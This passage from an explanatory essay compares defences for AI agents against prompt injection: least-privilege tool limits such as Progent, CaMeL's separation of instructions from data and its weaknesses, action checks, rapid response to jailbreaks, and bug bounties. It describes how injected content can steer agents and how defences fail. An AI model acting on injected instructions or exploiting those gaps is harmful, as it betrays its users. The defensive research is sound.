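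| | Chatbot | Agent with lasting access |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect and repair | 5 days | 120 days |
| Loss per day | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss per new class | $100,000 | $6 million |
| Expected loss per year | $26,000 | $1.56 million |

The agent's expected loss is 60 times the chatbot's, because its repair takes 24 times as long and its daily loss is 2.5 times as high. Uncertainty about the rate matters less than either system's repair time. The agent's expected loss is $840,000 at 0.14 new classes a year and about $2 million at 0.33, the rate from the generous total. The owner can't change the rate but may be able to shorten the repair.

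A repair time of 120 days is not far-fetched, since the altered SolarWinds updates went undetected for more than twice as long.

The estimate is too high because the formula assumes that every new class affects the system and that attackers use it at once. In the historical count, the median lag before the first known use was about six years. Losses would also vary widely around the average. At 0.26 classes a year, about 77% of years would bring no new class, but the agent's owner would lose $6 million when one arrived.

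Immediate harm is a bigger problem for the estimate, because fast repair reduces only damage that builds up over time. Suppose the first successful attack on the chatbot extracts an answer that causes $3 million of damage. The loss per new class is then $3.1 million, and cutting the repair time from five days to one reduces it by less than 3%.

### Limiting what an agent may do

An owner can reduce the loss from an attack without knowing what the attack will be. The oldest way is *least privilege*, which security engineers have recommended since the 1970s and which means giving a program only the access it needs for its current job. Yet according to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), an AI agent could by default call any of its tools at any time, even when an attacker might be controlling it.

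The rule of least privilege is hard to apply to agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that a language model in effect represents all possible programs at once, so nobody can list in advance the access it will need. Agents also don't reliably limit their own access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a tool with more access than necessary in over 30% of cases.

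*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which limits can apply: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, the details of each call (such as an email's recipient), the data that comes back, and the authority the agent passes to another agent.

*Progent* (2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and inputs. A language model writes the rules for each task, and ordinary code enforces them. Progent's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 everyday tasks with planted attacks. Narisetty and colleagues report that the success rate of attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

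Narisetty and colleagues, whose company makes security tools for agents, repeated part of the test with a much weaker model. The protection reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. They also tried an attack meant to fool the model that writes the rules, and it succeeded only 2.6% of the time, though they concede the attack may have been weak. But the protection also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and it required about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

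Least privilege also can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task requires. For example, an agent that has to send emails can still send a harmful one.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich published CaMeL, a system meant to give AI agents the separation that prepared statements gave databases. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison. In his description of CaMeL, one language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the untrusted material.

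Suppose a user wants to send Bob a reminder, and Bob's address is in an email. The first model writes a program that fetches the email, asks the second model for the address, and sends the reminder. The first model never sees the email, so text in the email can't add a step to the program. The email could still supply a false address, so CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before acting. If the address is unfamiliar, the system can ask the user for approval.

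This protection depends on a closed set of trusted sources and permitted actions, which the defender chooses, and not on how an attacker words an injection or whether anybody has seen the technique before.

Narisetty and colleagues report that in the developers' own test on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as an undefended agent for the median task.

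Other tests found a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a rerun with an adapted version of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the adapted version completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo overstates how well designs like CaMeL work, because an agent can plan all but six of its tasks before starting. It introduces 60 harder tasks in which the agent has to change its plan along the way and follow some helpful instructions from outside sources. Nearly all of the ten defences it tested either let through too many attacks or blocked too much legitimate work. According to *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defence, CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks.

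*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The adapted version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could not add steps to the plan, but they could mislead the agent about what was on the screen and steer it down a harmful branch of the plan.

The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that one agent may pass on untrusted text that the next agent treats as a trusted request. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own protection. The rate fell to zero when messages between agents also separated instructions from data. This separation made the agents less useful, but only modestly so for the strongest models. As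 with the padding oracles, the guarantee held only for the system it described, in this case a single agent.

Another weakness is that CaMeL depends on people. Somebody has to write and maintain its policies, and Willison worries that users who are constantly asked for approval will start saying yes to everything. CaMeL also doesn't try to prevent harm done through text alone, such as a misleading summary caused by a poisoned document.

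### Checking outcomes and responding quickly

Another approach is to judge what an agent is about to do, regardless of how an attacker persuaded it. Zorz describes researchers who trained agents to check before each action whether it served the user's request. On AgentDojo, ready-made injections then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and one agent completed 64.95% of its normal tasks, up from 61.86%. But attackers who revised their injections over about 250 tries exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The defence requires retraining each agent, and an attacker may be able to mislead the agent's own model, which makes the check.

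Defenders who use *rapid response* expect some attacks to succeed and try to prevent repeats. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on six known jailbreak strategies, starting with one successful example of each. A language model generated up to 1,000 attempted imitations of each strategy, which the researchers used to retrain a filter that screens users' requests. On average, the success rate of further attacks fell by 99.6% for the same strategies and 93.6% for unfamiliar variants of them. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Much of the benefit came from the imitations. About 12% of attacks still succeeded without them, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

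This result is compatible with the experiment in which a larger collection of attacks produced a weaker agent, because thousands of imitations can help against the strategy they imitate without helping against others. Peng and colleagues did not test a new class of attack, and they assumed that somebody would notice the first successful attack. They also warn that rapid response may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can cause substantial damage, as with the $3 million answer.

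Open bounties pay outsiders to report attacks, which can help defenders learn of new ones sooner. Peng and colleagues expect this monitoring to help most if the majority of people who find jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of real attackers. A bounty can occasionally buy a report of a new class of attack very cheaply, as Netscape's did with Kocher's timing attack.

A bounty that finds nothing is only weak evidence of safety, since other experts may find what its participants missed, as happened with one of Anthropic's systems. Some people who find an attack may also prefer to sell it to a broker who pays more.
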